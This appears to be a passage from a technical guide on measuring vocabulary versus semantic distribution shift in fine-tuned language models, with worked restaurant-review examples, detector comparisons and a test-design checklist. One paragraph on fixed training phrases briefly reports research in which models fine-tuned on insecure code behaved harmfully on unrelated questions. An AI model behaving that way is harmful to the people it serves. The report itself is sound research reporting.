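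Suppose every restaurant review has two content words, one for the topic and one for the sentiment. The sentiment word is "good" for praise and "bad" for a complaint. The topic word is always "waiter" in reviews about service. In reviews about food, it is "food" half the time, "soup" a quarter of the time and "bread" a quarter of the time. As before, half of the fine-tuning reviews are praise, half are about food, and 90% of the food reviews are praise.

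"Waiter", "good" and "bad" then each make up 25% of the content words, "food" makes up 12.5%, and "soup" and "bread" make up 6.25% each. In base 2, −log P_train is 2 bits for "waiter", "good" and "bad", 3 bits for "food", and 4 bits for "soup" and "bread". The average over the fine-tuning data is 2.375 bits. The table compares this average with those for three sets of new reviews.

| | Reviews about food | Praise among food reviews | Average vocabulary drift |
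|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning data | 50% | 90% | 2.375 bits |
| Reviewers name the dish and no longer write "food" | 50% | 90% | 2.5 bits |
| The topic proportions reverse | 50% | 10% | 2.375 bits |
| Complaints about food multiply | 80% | 44% | 2.6 bits |

In the last row, 35% of the reviews praise the food, 15% praise the service, 45% complain about the food and 5% complain about the service. Reviewers use no new words and express each concept as before, yet the metric rises by 0.225 bits, almost twice as much as when they change their wording. The rise comes entirely from the larger share of food reviews, and it would be just as large if 90% of them were still praise. When the topic proportions reverse but both topics stay equally common, the metric doesn't change.

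One remedy is to mark the topic of each review in a sample from both datasets and compare words only within a topic. Among food reviews, the topic word has an average surprise of 1.5 bits in the fine-tuning data. The average stays at 1.5 bits when complaints about food become more common, but rises to 2 bits when reviewers name the dish. This comparison estimates the change in P(x | c) directly, and the same annotations provide the counts for P(c, y). Atom and compound divergence, which compare the frequencies of single elements and of their combinations, rely on a similar separation. But if the annotators don't mark a property such as the reviewer's nationality, any change in how common it is will look like a change in wording.

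### Diversity shift and correlation shift

*OoD-Bench*, by Ye, Li and colleagues, has a separate formula for each kind of shift, although the paper deals only with images. It assumes that some features of an image determine its label and that others, *z*, do not. An airplane is an airplane whatever its colour, for example. Let *p* be the distribution of the training data and *q* that of the test data. Diversity shift concerns the set S of features *z* that occur on only one side:

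D_div = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz.

Correlation shift concerns the set T of features that occur on both sides but may go with different labels:

D_cor = ½ ∫_T √(p(z) q(z)) Σ_y |p(y | z) − q(y | z)| dz.

Both values lie between 0 and 1. The square root gives little weight to features that are rare on either side.

In the review example, *z* can be the topic, and the integral becomes a sum over food and service. Reversing the topic proportions leaves each topic's share at 0.5 but changes the probability of each label given the topic by 0.8. The correlation shift is therefore ½ × [0.5 × (0.8 + 0.8) + 0.5 × (0.8 + 0.8)] = 0.8, and the diversity shift is 0 because both topics occur in both datasets.

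Diversity shift matches vocabulary shift less well. If *z* is the topic word and reviewers replace "food", "soup" and "bread" with words that never occurred in the fine-tuning data, the diversity shift is 0.5. If they only write "food" less often and "soup" more often, the vocabulary has still shifted, though more mildly, but the diversity shift is 0 because every word still occurs in both datasets. The correlation shift is also 0, because each word is as likely as before to appear with praise.

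Real images don't come with a list of their features, so Ye and colleagues estimate the two values in three steps:

1. They train a neural network to tell, from an image and its label, whether the pair came from the training or the test data. Every label is equally common on both sides. The network condenses each image into eight numbers.
2. They estimate how densely the images from each side fill the space of these eight numbers. The method, kernel density estimation, puts a small smooth bump on each data point and adds up the bumps.
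3. They draw 10,000 points from the combined data. Where one of the densities is practically zero, the difference between them counts towards diversity shift. Where both are clearly above zero, the difference in label probabilities counts towards correlation shift.

They checked the method on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green whose colour predicts the label. They set the parameter that controls the link between colour and label to 0.1 in the training images and varied it in the test images. For comparison, they computed the earth mover's distance, a general measure of how much work it takes to turn one distribution into another.

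| Colour-label parameter in the test images | Earth mover's distance | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 (as in training) | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1, with blue digits | 0.29 | 0.93 | 0.00 |

The general distance hardly changes as the link between colour and label reverses, much as vocabulary drift stayed the same when the topic proportions reversed. The two new measures behave as intended. They also offer a plausible explanation for why models do worse on ImageNet-V2 than on the older ImageNet, although the two sets of photographs look almost the same. The estimated diversity shift between them is 0.01 and the correlation shift is 0.49.

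However, the estimates can be very noisy. The estimated diversity shift for Camelyon, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, was 1.07 with an error of 0.80, although the formula cannot give a value above 1. With a different network, one estimate for PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, reached 2.68.

The formulas also apply to text, but the first step of the estimation would probably cause problems. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He trained simple classifiers on word counts to tell two collections of text apart. The AUROC was at least 0.967 for all 12 pairs of collections from different domains. A network trained for the same task could therefore succeed using vocabulary alone, without representing topic or sentiment. The two collections would then hardly overlap in the network's eight numbers,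 and nearly all of the difference would count as diversity shift. A large vocabulary shift could therefore hide a semantic shift. Ye and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in Colored MNIST when they kept the reversed link and made the colours more different.

This matters because real data usually contain both shifts, although researchers tend to study them one at a time, as *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues* (2023) points out for images. The estimation also needs labelled examples from the new source, and a developer with many of those could measure the model's accuracy directly.

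### Perplexity and confidence

Without labels, developers can still use out-of-distribution detection, which scores how unfamiliar each new text is. Arora and colleagues compared two such scores. For the first, they fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on the training texts and computed its perplexity on each new text. Perplexity is high when the model assigns low probability to the words in the text. The second score was the confidence of a fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier, which is the probability it assigns to its most likely label.

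*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) divides the features of a text into background features *b*, which are independent of the label, and semantic features *s*, which depend on it. In film reviews, "movie" is a background feature and "best" is a semantic one. In the paper's experiments, "semantic shift" means that the new data contains classes that were absent from training, not that the correlation between features and labels has changed. The term is still used this way, for example in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025).

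A short derivation explains why the two scores respond to different changes. If background and semantic features are independent, then

p(y | x) ∝ p(b | y) · p(s | y) · p(y) = p(b) · p(s | y) · p(y) ∝ p(s | y) · p(y).

The factor p(b) is the same for every label, so it has no effect on which label is most probable or by how much. An ideal classifier is as confident about a book review as about a film review if both contain the same words of praise. Perplexity, however, depends on every word in the text. Arora and colleagues confirmed in a simulation, where they knew the true probabilities, that confidence could not detect a background shift of any size.

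Their results on real text mostly follow the same pattern. The table gives AUROC as a percentage, so random guessing scores 50. SST-2 and IMDB contain film reviews, Yelp contains business reviews, and SNLI, MultiNLI and RTE contain sentence pairs.

| Training data | New data | Perplexity (AUROC) | Confidence (AUROC) | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | IMDB | 97.9 | 66.2 | −1.8 |
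| SST-2 | Yelp | 98.7 | 57.5 | +0.6 |
| Yelp | SST-2 | 98.9 | 85.9 | −9.3 |
| SNLI | RTE | 94.6 | 78.7 | −22.6 |
| MultiNLI | RTE | 68.0 | 76.5 | −8.3 |
| 5 classes of news | 36 other classes | 60.2 | 78.9 | |
| 4 classes of Wikipedia articles | 10 other classes | 75.4 | 88.8 | |

Perplexity was the better detector for 11 of the 12 pairs from different domains, and confidence was better for both sets of new classes. But perplexity is a poor measure of how much a shift harms the classifier. It separated IMDB from SST-2 and RTE from SNLI about equally well, although the classifier lost 1.8 points in one case and 22.6 in the other. Confidence is somewhat more informative, since a well-calibrated classifier stays confident on new texts that it gets right. Its poor detection score on Yelp therefore partly reflects the classifier's accuracy on those reviews.

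The loss of 22.6 points may not be due to new wording alone. SNLI's give-away words, such as "Nobody", probably predict the label less well in RTE, which comes from other sources. RTE also has two labels, while SNLI has three. Neither score shows how much each difference contributed.

One of their tests comes much closer to a semantic shift in the sense of the two-factor model. Annotators edited IMDB reviews as little as possible to flip the sentiment, so unchanged details such as the genre and the actors now appeared with the opposite label. Perplexity reached an AUROC of only 53.5 on these reviews, and confidence reached 63.7. Even a word-count classifier trained on examples from both datasets reached 77.5.

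Confidence is also a weak measure when the classifier relies on a shortcut. In MultiNLI, one sentence often follows from another when the two share most of their words. HANS, a set of test sentences made from templates, has many pairs that share their words but in which neither sentence follows from the other. A classifier that relies on overlap will be confident and wrong on these pairs, and confidence scored 55.0, little better than guessing. Perplexity scored 98.3, but this probably reflects the templates' stilted wording, which would be absent from natural sentences that break the same shortcut.

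### Later work on detection

The division between the two types of score reappears in *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues, 2023). Its detector, BLOOD, measures how strongly a tiny change in the representation at one layer would alter the representation at the next. The method assumes that training makes these steps smoother for familiar texts than for unfamiliar ones. With a RoBERTa classifier, BLOOD's AUROC was 62.7 when the texts changed from SST-2 to Yelp, compared with 54.3 for confidence. For unseen classes of newsgroup posts, BLOOD reached 61.6 and confidence 69.5. BLOOD measures how the model processes a text, which may be why it responds more to background than the classifier's output does. It needs neither the training texts nor a second language model, but its AUROC of 62.7 is far below what Arora and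 colleagues got from perplexity on the same change of domain.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that better scores of this kind will not solve the problem. A classifier learns only what distinguishes its own classes, so its features and its uncertainty may not contain the information needed to detect a text from another distribution. The derivation above is a simple case of this. The paper also describes failures of models that estimate input density, as perplexity does for text.

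Recent results on computer code support this pessimism. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts*, fine-tuned five small models, including RoBERTa and CodeT5, and tested them on programs with different names or a different syntax. On one set of Python programs, the change in syntax lowered the classifiers' accuracy by between 12.62 and 15.69 points. All nine detectors had an AUROC below 59.

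A measure of the models' internal representations was more closely associated with the drops in performance. For many of the test programs, Shi and colleagues had a rewritten version that does the same thing, and they computed the average cosine similarity between the model's representations of each pair. Because both versions do the same thing, this comparison comes close to isolating a vocabulary shift. For shifts without such pairs, they compared the average representations of each class. The similarity was 0.940 where performance fell and 0.982 elsewhere. The difference is small, and it doesn't show that the change in representation caused the errors.

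Perplexity may be less useful for larger models. Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models on one set of user prompts and measured their perplexity on another. Perplexity differed less from its value for random samples than their other measures did from theirs, even between prompts from different places, where MAUVE showed a very large difference. They suspect that the models had seen so much text before fine-tuning that few prompts were hard for them to predict. The contrast with GPT-2 is suggestive, but it isn't a controlled comparison, because Arora and colleagues scored single texts from separate collections, while Seegmiller and Preum compared sets of prompts to the same service.

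MAUVE was more useful in that study. As the time gap between the old and new prompts grew, their MAUVE similarity fell and the model trained on old prompts tended to lose more often. But MAUVE values were not comparable across kinds of shift, because prompts from different user groups scored as more similar than prompts from different periods, yet led to far more losses.

### Measures that use the label

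A few recent methods also use labels. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) presents SHIFT, a set of statistical tests that check separately whether covariate shift or outcome shift (a change in P(y | x)) has caused a substantial loss of accuracy in some subgroup of the new data. In one case study, a toxicity classifier for online comments was applied to comments that mention women. The tests found that covariate shift had lowered accuracy by more than 5% in a subgroup making up at least 5% of the data (p = 0.00), but found no evidence of such a loss from outcome shift (p = 0.83).

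Vocabulary shift and semantic shift both remain possible, since either can count as covariate shift. Learning more about the cause with SHIFT requires variables that a person can interpret. The paper suggests getting them from a model that first predicts a list of concepts from the text.

*Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (2026) uses a simpler measure that comes close to correlation shift for text. For any linguistic feature, it takes the average in human-written texts minus the average in machine-written texts. It computes this difference *f* once for the training data and once for the test data, and then subtracts:

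Δ_f = f(train) − f(test).

A value near 0 means the feature separates the two classes as it did in training. The paper then correlates Δ_f with the change in the detectors' performance across seven language models and four datasets, to find the features whose shifts accompany poor generalisation. A correlation doesn't prove that a detector relied on the feature, since features often change together.

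In the restaurant reviews, this measure can detect a shift that word counts miss. Let *f* be the share of food reviews among praise minus their share among complaints. In the fine-tuning data, *f* is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. After the topic proportions reverse, it is −0.8, so Δ_f is 1.6 even though vocabulary drift did not change. When complaints about food multiply, *f* is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 and Δ_f is 1.0. When reviewers only name the dish, Δ_f is 0.

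That last result holds only if someone has marked the topic of each review. If the feature is the word "food" instead, *f* is 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.4 in the fine-tuning data and 0 once reviewers stop using the word. Δ_f is then 0.4, even though food reviews are positive as often as before. So a measure that uses labels can still register a vocabulary shift as a semantic one if it counts words instead of concepts.

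## How can a test change one and hold the other fixed?

A test can separate the two shifts by using four sets of examples, which cross old or new words with an old or changed correlation. This is a two-by-two test. Write *A* for accuracy, with the words named first and the correlation second. Then

effect of new words = A(new, old) − A(old, old)

effect of the changed correlation = A(old, new) − A(old, old)

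interaction = A(new, new) − A(new, old) − A(old, new) + A(old, old)

The interaction is the amount by which the effect of both changes together differs from the sum of their separate effects.

Three imaginary classifiers are fine-tuned on restaurant reviews in which 90% of the food reviews are praise and 90% of the service reviews are complaints. The first memorised the sentiment words in those reviews. The second recognises the topic in any wording and answers "praise" for food and "complaint" for service. The third follows the same rule but recognises only the topic words it memorised. The new words replace every topic and sentiment word from the fine-tuning data. If a classifier recognises nothing in a review, it guesses and is right half the time.

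| | Memorised sentiment words | Recognises topic in any wording | Memorised topic words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old words, old correlation | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| New words, old correlation | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Old words, reversed correlation | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| New words, reversed correlation | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| Effect of new words | −50 points | 0 | −40 points |
| Effect of reversed correlation | 0 | −80 points | −80 points |
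| Interaction | 0 | 0 | +80 points |

If a developer changes only the words, the second classifier still scores 90% and looks robust, even though it ignores sentiment. The first classifier gets a perfect score if only the correlation changes, but it can't classify reviews written in new slang. Changing both brings the first and third classifiers down to 50%, for different reasons. Once the correlation has reversed, new words raise the third classifier's score from 10% to 50%, because it can't apply its bad rule to a topic it doesn't recognise.

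The two correlation settings contain the same four types of review in different proportions. If *f* is the accuracy on reviews that fit the old link between topic and sentiment, and *b* the accuracy on those that break it, reversing the link changes overall accuracy by −0.8(*f* − *b*), because the share of fitting reviews falls from 90% to 10%. A tester can therefore measure *f* and *b* once in old words and once in new words, and use them to calculate overall accuracy in both settings. This works if the model judges each review separately.

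Measuring an interaction precisely takes more data than measuring a single score. With 1,000 separate examples in each set and accuracies near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 3 points for a single score and about 6 points for the interaction. Using the same reviews in both wordings usually narrows the interaction's margin.

### Changing only the words

The smallest change a tester can make is to replace one word with a synonym, such as "delicious" with "scrumptious", which hardly changes the sentence's length, grammar or content. But few synonyms match exactly ("cheap" is ruder than "inexpensive"), and the replacement is barely a shift for a model that learned both words before fine-tuning.

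A paraphrase changes grammar as well as vocabulary, as in the tweets that GPT-4o-mini rewrote. The rewriting model may also make complaints more polite or give every text the same tidy style. To check whether these other changes lower accuracy, the same model can produce a control rewrite of each review that keeps its topic and sentiment words. If accuracy falls as much on the control as on the full paraphrase, the new topic and sentiment words are probably not the cause.

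Renaming suits texts in which the names are arbitrary, such as variables in a program or the letters used for variables in Corr2Cause, a set of questions about inferring causes from correlations. Consistent renaming leaves the right answer unchanged, which paraphrasing cannot guarantee. But replacing a name with a placeholder also removes any hint the old name gave, and replacing it with a misleading name adds a false hint, so neither change only makes the words unfamiliar.

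Nonsense substitution removes all familiar associations. Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, replaced words with strings of similar length, made either from random letters or from alternating consonants and vowels. This works only if the model can learn what the strings mean from its training examples or the prompt, or if the answer depends on structure alone. For example, a model can't tell whether "The soup was tavoke" is praise without learning what "tavoke" means. Nonsense words are therefore more common in tests of logic and grammar, some of which also include commonsense and anti-commonsense versions of the same problems.

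### Changing only the correlations

Resampling leaves every text as it is and changes how often each type appears. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, built a dial for this. They trained small language models to apply sequences of functions to strings of letters, for example to sort the letters and then keep only the vowels. At a setting of 0, every function is equally common at every position in the sequence. As the setting approaches 1, functions become more common at some positions in training and at other positions in the test. They measured the difference as

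D_pos = (1/*k*) Σ D_KL(P_test(T_i) ‖ P_train(T_i)),

where *k* is the length of the sequence, T_i is the function at position *i*, and D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ. Accuracy fell steadily as the divergence rose, both for models that wrote only the final string and for models that also wrote the intermediate ones. A tester could do the same with reviews by lowering the share of praise among food reviews from 90% to 70%, 50%, 30% and 10%. A steady decline over five settings is better evidence of a shortcut than one low score.

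Resampling also changes anything else that the chosen examples have in common. Praise for service makes up 5% of the fine-tuning reviews. If most of it is about hotel restaurants, raising its share to 45% also adds many hotel reviews to the test. The total for each topic and each sentiment should stay the same, so that word frequencies don't change.

Another method is to compose new examples from familiar parts. The dataset *COGS* (2020) tests whether a model can translate English sentences into logical formulas. In the training sentences, "hedgehog" appears only as the subject, as in "A hedgehog ate the cake", but in some test sentences it is the object. The tester controls exactly which combinations occur, but the sentences are artificial. COGS also doesn't keep word frequencies the same in training and testing, so a test word can be both rare and in a new role.

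Annotators can also edit a real text as little as possible until its label changes, as they did with the film reviews that Arora and colleagues used. This keeps the author, topic and length nearly the same. Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar used contrasting examples of this general kind in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022) to study models that rely on the words two texts share. However, the annotators' editing habits can introduce a new shortcut. If they turn most praise into complaints by adding "not", a model may do well on the edited set just by relying on that word.

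### Atom and compound divergence

Developers can also search for a way to split a large dataset so that each part is equally common in the training and test examples, but the combinations of parts differ as much as possible. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, call the parts atoms and the combinations compounds. Suppose the training questions are "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" A test question could then be "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?", which combines their parts in a new way.

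The method compares frequencies with the Chernoff coefficient,

C_α(P ‖ Q) = Σ p_k^α · q_k^(1−α),

where p_k and q_k are the shares of item *k* in the training and test data. The coefficient is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they have no items in common. The two divergences are

atom divergence: D_A = 1 − C_0.5(atoms in training ‖ atoms in test)

compound divergence: D_C = 1 − C_0.1(compounds in training ‖ compounds in test).

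With α = 0.5, both datasets count equally. With α = 0.1, whether a compound occurred in training matters much more than how common it was there.

Keysers and colleagues applied this to CFQ, a set of 239,357 English questions, each paired with a database query, that a program generated from grammar rules. The atoms are the rules, and the compounds are the ways the rules combine. A search algorithm adds one question at a time to the training or test set, choosing the question that keeps both divergences closest to their targets, and sometimes removes a question to avoid getting stuck. The resulting splits have an atom divergence of at most 0.02 and reach a compound divergence of about 0.7.

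They trained three kinds of neural network from scratch, each time on about 96,000 questions, and repeated the experiment on SCAN, a smaller set of commands such as "turn left twice and jump". The table gives accuracy on random splits and on splits with maximum compound divergence (MCD).

| | CFQ, random | CFQ, MCD | SCAN, random | SCAN, MCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 97.4% | 14.9% | 99.9% | 6.1% |
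| Transformer | 98.5% | 17.9% | 100.0% | 1.1% |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0% | 18.9% | 99.9% | 1.2% |

This comes close to a semantic shift without a vocabulary shift, but the splits don't hold everything else fixed. On CFQ, the queries the models wrote were on average 16% to 27% shorter in training than in the test. Length probably isn't the main cause of the differences in accuracy, since across many splits the length ratios explained only 11% to 22% of the variation, while compound divergence explained 81% to 88%.

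Compound divergence is better at detecting absent combinations than reversed ones. In the restaurant data, let the atoms be the two topics and two sentiments, and the compounds their four pairings. Reversing the correlation leaves the atom divergence at 0. The four pairings change from 45%, 5%, 5% and 45% to 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%, which gives

D_C = 1 − 2(0.45^0.1 · 0.05^0.9 + 0.05^0.1 · 0.45^0.9) ≈ 0.15.

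So the divergence is fairly low for a reversal that takes a topic-based classifier from 90% to 10% accuracy, because all four pairings of topic and sentiment occurred in training. If the fine-tuning data had contained only praise of food and complaints about service, the divergence would be 1. When training includes some counterexamples to a shortcut, the correlation shift from *OoD-Bench* (0.8 for this reversal) is more informative.

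### From generated questions to natural ones

Real questions don't come with a record of the rules that produced them, so *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (Shaw, Chang and colleagues, 2020) takes the atoms and compounds from the database queries the model should write. In one query language, "longest" and "river" are atoms and "longest(river)" is a compound. The paper also loosens the rule for atoms, requiring only that each one appear in training at least once.

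They fine-tuned T5-Base, a language model with 220 million parameters, on two datasets of human-written questions. On GeoQuery, which is about US geography, accuracy was 91.1% with a random split and 54.3% with high compound divergence. On Spider, which covers many databases, accuracy was 82.0% and 60.9% respectively. The looser rule makes the GeoQuery result harder to interpret. In 53% of the wrong answers, the correct query contained an atom that the model had seen in only one training example, so part of the drop in accuracy may come from rare atoms rather than new combinations.

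In ordinary text, even a random split produces some divergence between training and test data. *On Using Distribution-Based Compositionality Assessment to Evaluate Compositional Generalisation in Machine Translation* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2023) used speeches from the European Parliament. Its atoms were mainly dictionary forms of words, and its compounds were pairs of words with the grammatical relation between them. Random splits had atom divergences of 0.13 to 0.28 and compound divergences of 0.52 to 0.60, because most pairs of words are rare. The researchers left out very common and very rare words, then selected splits with an atom divergence of about 0.001 and a compound divergence of 1.0. Translation quality was modestly but consistently lower on these splits than on random ones for all four target languages. The random splits had less similar atoms, which should have made them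 harder, so the comparison probably understates the effect of new combinations.

### Results since 2019

Fine-tuned language models did better on the CFQ splits than the networks of 2019, but still poorly. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) lists average accuracies of 34.6% for T5-base and 49.5% for the three-billion-parameter T5-3B. LeAR, a system designed for this kind of problem, reached 90.9%. Drozdov and colleagues got 95.0% from Codex, an OpenAI model for code, without fine-tuning it on CFQ. Their method breaks each question into simpler ones, solves them in order, and puts worked examples of the relevant parts in the prompt. The high score reflects this whole procedure, which turns a new combination into a series of more familiar steps.

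CFQ is thus no longer hard for the best methods. But according to *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026), modern language models are still unreliable at solving new problems by combining familiar ones, even though they can do superhuman tasks.

A high score may also mean that the test combinations weren't really new. Suppose one function returns the most frequent letter of a string, another keeps only the vowels, and a third sorts the letters. If the most frequent letter is a vowel, several orders of these functions give the same result. A model that learned one order can then answer for another without combining anything. To prevent this, Pruthi and colleagues ran every pair of sequences on 1,000 inputs, linked any two that agreed at least 1% of the time, and put each linked group entirely in either training or the test. The models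 that wrote only final answers had scored 90% to 100% on new strings with familiar sequences, but their accuracy fell to near zero on sequences that computed something new.

Those models were tiny, with three layers, and were trained only on this task. But the researchers also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a much larger pretrained model. Adding equivalent combinations to the fine-tuning set significantly improved its accuracy at predicting the output of real programs. A tester should therefore check whether a combination requires a new answer, not only whether its word sequence is new.

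A low score on one split can also mislead, because it reflects the training examples as well as the model. Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, made simple changes to the SCAN training data, after which standard models generalised almost perfectly to a word they had seen in only one context. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, generated more than a hundred versions of SCAN and found better generalisation where the training data contained more kinds of structure. They point out that this contradicts the idea that compound divergence explains how hard a test is.

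Researchers also disagree about which tests are fair. In the COGS training data, phrases such as "on the plate" follow only objects, but in one set of test sentences they follow subjects, as in "The pizza in the oven burned." Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts (2025), in *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*, argue that the training data for a hard COGS task leave the right rule ambiguous or even contradict it. Moisio and colleagues reply that such a task is harder but still reasonable, and report that adding other kinds of noun phrase to the training data helped. Their result is good evidence that a model can learn the rule without seeing the exact combination. But the original data may still give it too little reason to choose that rule, as when every food review is praise.

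### Words the model already knows

COGS controls where "hedgehog" appears in the fine-tuning data, but not in the billions of words used for pretraining. Many sentences in that earlier text surely had "hedgehog" as an object, so the combination that COGS treats as new is not new to a pretrained model.

An experiment on COGS tested this by fine-tuning T5-base with the controlled words replaced. Some versions used invented strings, which the tokenizer splits into several familiar tokens. Others replaced each word with a single new token that had no pretrained representation. Accuracy on the full set of new combinations fell from 83% to between 64% and 69% with invented strings, and to between 6% and 32% with new tokens. The researchers also tested the replaced words in their familiar roles, which makes the experiment a two-by-two test. The table gives the results for examples that put a controlled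 word in a new role.

| Form of the controlled words | Familiar role | New role |
|---|---|---|
| Real words | 97.3% | 96.3% |
| Invented strings | 70–78% | 74–80% |
| New tokens with random starting values | 79.3% | 36.8% |
| New tokens starting from an average of existing ones | 37.9% | 7.0% |

With invented strings, the model did no worse in new roles than in familiar ones. The loss was an effect of the words themselves, and there is no sign that knowledge from pretraining had masked an inability to recombine them. But with randomly initialised new tokens, the interaction is 36.8 − 79.3 − 96.3 + 97.3 = −41.5 points. Both versions contain words the model has never seen, so how a new word enters the model can determine the result. Strings are the more realistic test for a developer who expects new slang, because users type letters rather than add tokens to the model.

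Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment with invented strings on GeoQuery and SCAN. The accuracy of pretrained models fell sharply, while models without pretraining did about as well as before. This makes sense, since "river" is as meaningless as any other string to a model that has never read English. Models may also have seen a test's combinations in earlier training. In *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, Peng, Uselis and colleagues found that models that match images with text were most accurate on combinations they had already seen.

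### Tokens, format and difficulty

An unfamiliar word often takes more tokens than a familiar one, which makes the text longer for the model even if it looks the same length to a reader. The output format can matter as much. In COGS, the formulas mark each variable with the characters "x _". *ReCOGS* (2023) reports that removing this redundant prefix, which changed neither the task nor the meaning, raised a Transformer's accuracy by nearly 30% on one set of new combinations. Sun and colleagues found that some models lost points only because their software put spaces in different places, so they standardised the spacing before comparing answers.

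New combinations may also be harder than old ones for reasons other than novelty. For example, a question with four steps gives a model more chances to make a mistake than a question with one. *Composition Collapse* (2026) partly controls for this by counting a question only if the model gives consistent answers about every underlying fact across several paraphrases. A stricter condition also requires the model to answer each sub-question correctly on its own. Few questions may remain after this filtering. For models without post-training, fewer than five questions of each length met the first condition. Even among the remaining questions, distraction or a badly formatted answer can look like a failure to combine facts.

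*Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) instead controls where each operation appears in the training data. Its tasks apply operations such as reversing or rotating to a row of symbols. For each operation, one training set for the model Qwen3-4B includes it as a single step but leaves it out of every longer chain. If the model can do the operation alone but fails to use it in a chain of familiar length, unfamiliarity with the operation can't explain the failure.

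### Labels and fixed phrases

A rewrite can change the correct label. "The portions were sick" may be praise, but a rewriting model could turn it into "The portions were disgusting" and keep the positive label. Suppose this makes 5% of the labels wrong. A two-way classifier that would be right 95% of the time then scores 0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 5% = 90.5%, and it looks as if the new words caused the 4.5-point drop. Counterfactual edits have the same problem if the editor thinks the label has flipped but other readers disagree.

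Fixed phrases are easier to overlook. If every fine-tuning example begins with the same instruction, the model may learn to behave as trained mainly when that instruction is present, which AI safety researchers call conditionalization. If the test with new words also uses a different instruction, its score reflects both changes. If all the test sets repeat the training instruction, the scores may be higher than they would be in ordinary use. Under the earlier rule, a phrase that goes with the trained behaviour is a concept, so removing it is a semantic shift, even if the change in wording looks small.

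The effect can be large, but its direction varies. In experiments that taught Qwen models two traits at once, such as writing in French and being playful, adding an irrelevant sentence to every training prompt partly or fully suppressed some of the traits when the test left the sentence out. Models trained on insecure code behaved harmfully on unrelated questions significantly less often when the system prompt changed from Qwen's default to "You are a helpful assistant." But when the traits were writing in Spanish and in capital letters, irrelevant prompts made them carry over better to other conversations. Each result came from a single training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

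Varying the instruction during training reduces the problem but may not remove it, because even the markers that separate chat turns can act as a cue.

### Choosing more than one test

Sun and colleagues compared how 18 splits of four datasets ranked six kinds of model. The average rank correlation between two splits was 0.22, where 1 means an identical order, and only 10 of the 153 pairs exceeded 0.7. Chance differences between training runs explain only part of this disagreement, since repeating the same split with other random seeds gave an average of 0.76. Splits of the same dataset agreed slightly more often than splits that used the same method on different datasets. A model that handles new combinations in one dataset may therefore fail in another, so a developer should build the test from the kind of text the model will receive.

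### A checklist

1. List the concepts before building the test. Include the label, any property that correlates with it, and any instruction, template or format that the fine-tuning examples share.
2. Build all four sets. Keep each topic and each label as common as before, and use the same underlying texts in both wordings where possible.
3. Ask people who haven't seen the old labels to label a sample of the rewritten and edited texts. Remove examples on which they disagree.
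4. Check that only the intended factor has changed. Compare word frequencies within each topic for the correlation test, and count topics and labels together for the wording test.
5. Compare the length of the texts in words and in tokens. Keep the answer format the same, and ignore differences in spacing when scoring.
6. Test each part alone before testing the combination, and check that the combination requires an answer the model couldn't copy from an equivalent one.
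7. Assume that a pretrained model has seen any real word in many contexts. Add a version with invented strings if the task allows it, and test those strings in familiar roles too.
8. Run the model on all four sets before fine-tuning, if it can do the task at all. A set that was already harder for it may simply be harder.
9. Vary the instruction in the test prompts, and include some without the phrase used in training.
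10. Choose training settings using only data from the fine-tuning source. Keysers and colleagues warn that tuning on examples from the test distribution leaks information about it.
11. Repeat the fine-tuning with several random seeds, and report all four scores, both effects and the interaction with their margins of error.

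## What happens when the vocabulary changes?

Pretrained language models usually lose only a point or two of accuracy when text from a new source differs mainly in vocabulary. Fine-tuning can make them much more sensitive to such changes. A model fine-tuned on examples with a narrow, formulaic vocabulary may fail on common words because those examples never used them, even though the words appeared often in pretraining.

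### Pretrained models against older ones

*Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu et al., 2020) compared thirteen models under changes of style, topic and vocabulary. The simplest model only counted words. Others fed pretrained word vectors, which give words with similar meanings similar numbers, into a small network that learned the task from scratch. The rest were transformers such as BERT and RoBERTa, which start the task with a fully pretrained network. Each model was trained on one part of a dataset, such as reviews of American restaurants, and tested on another, such as reviews of Japanese ones.

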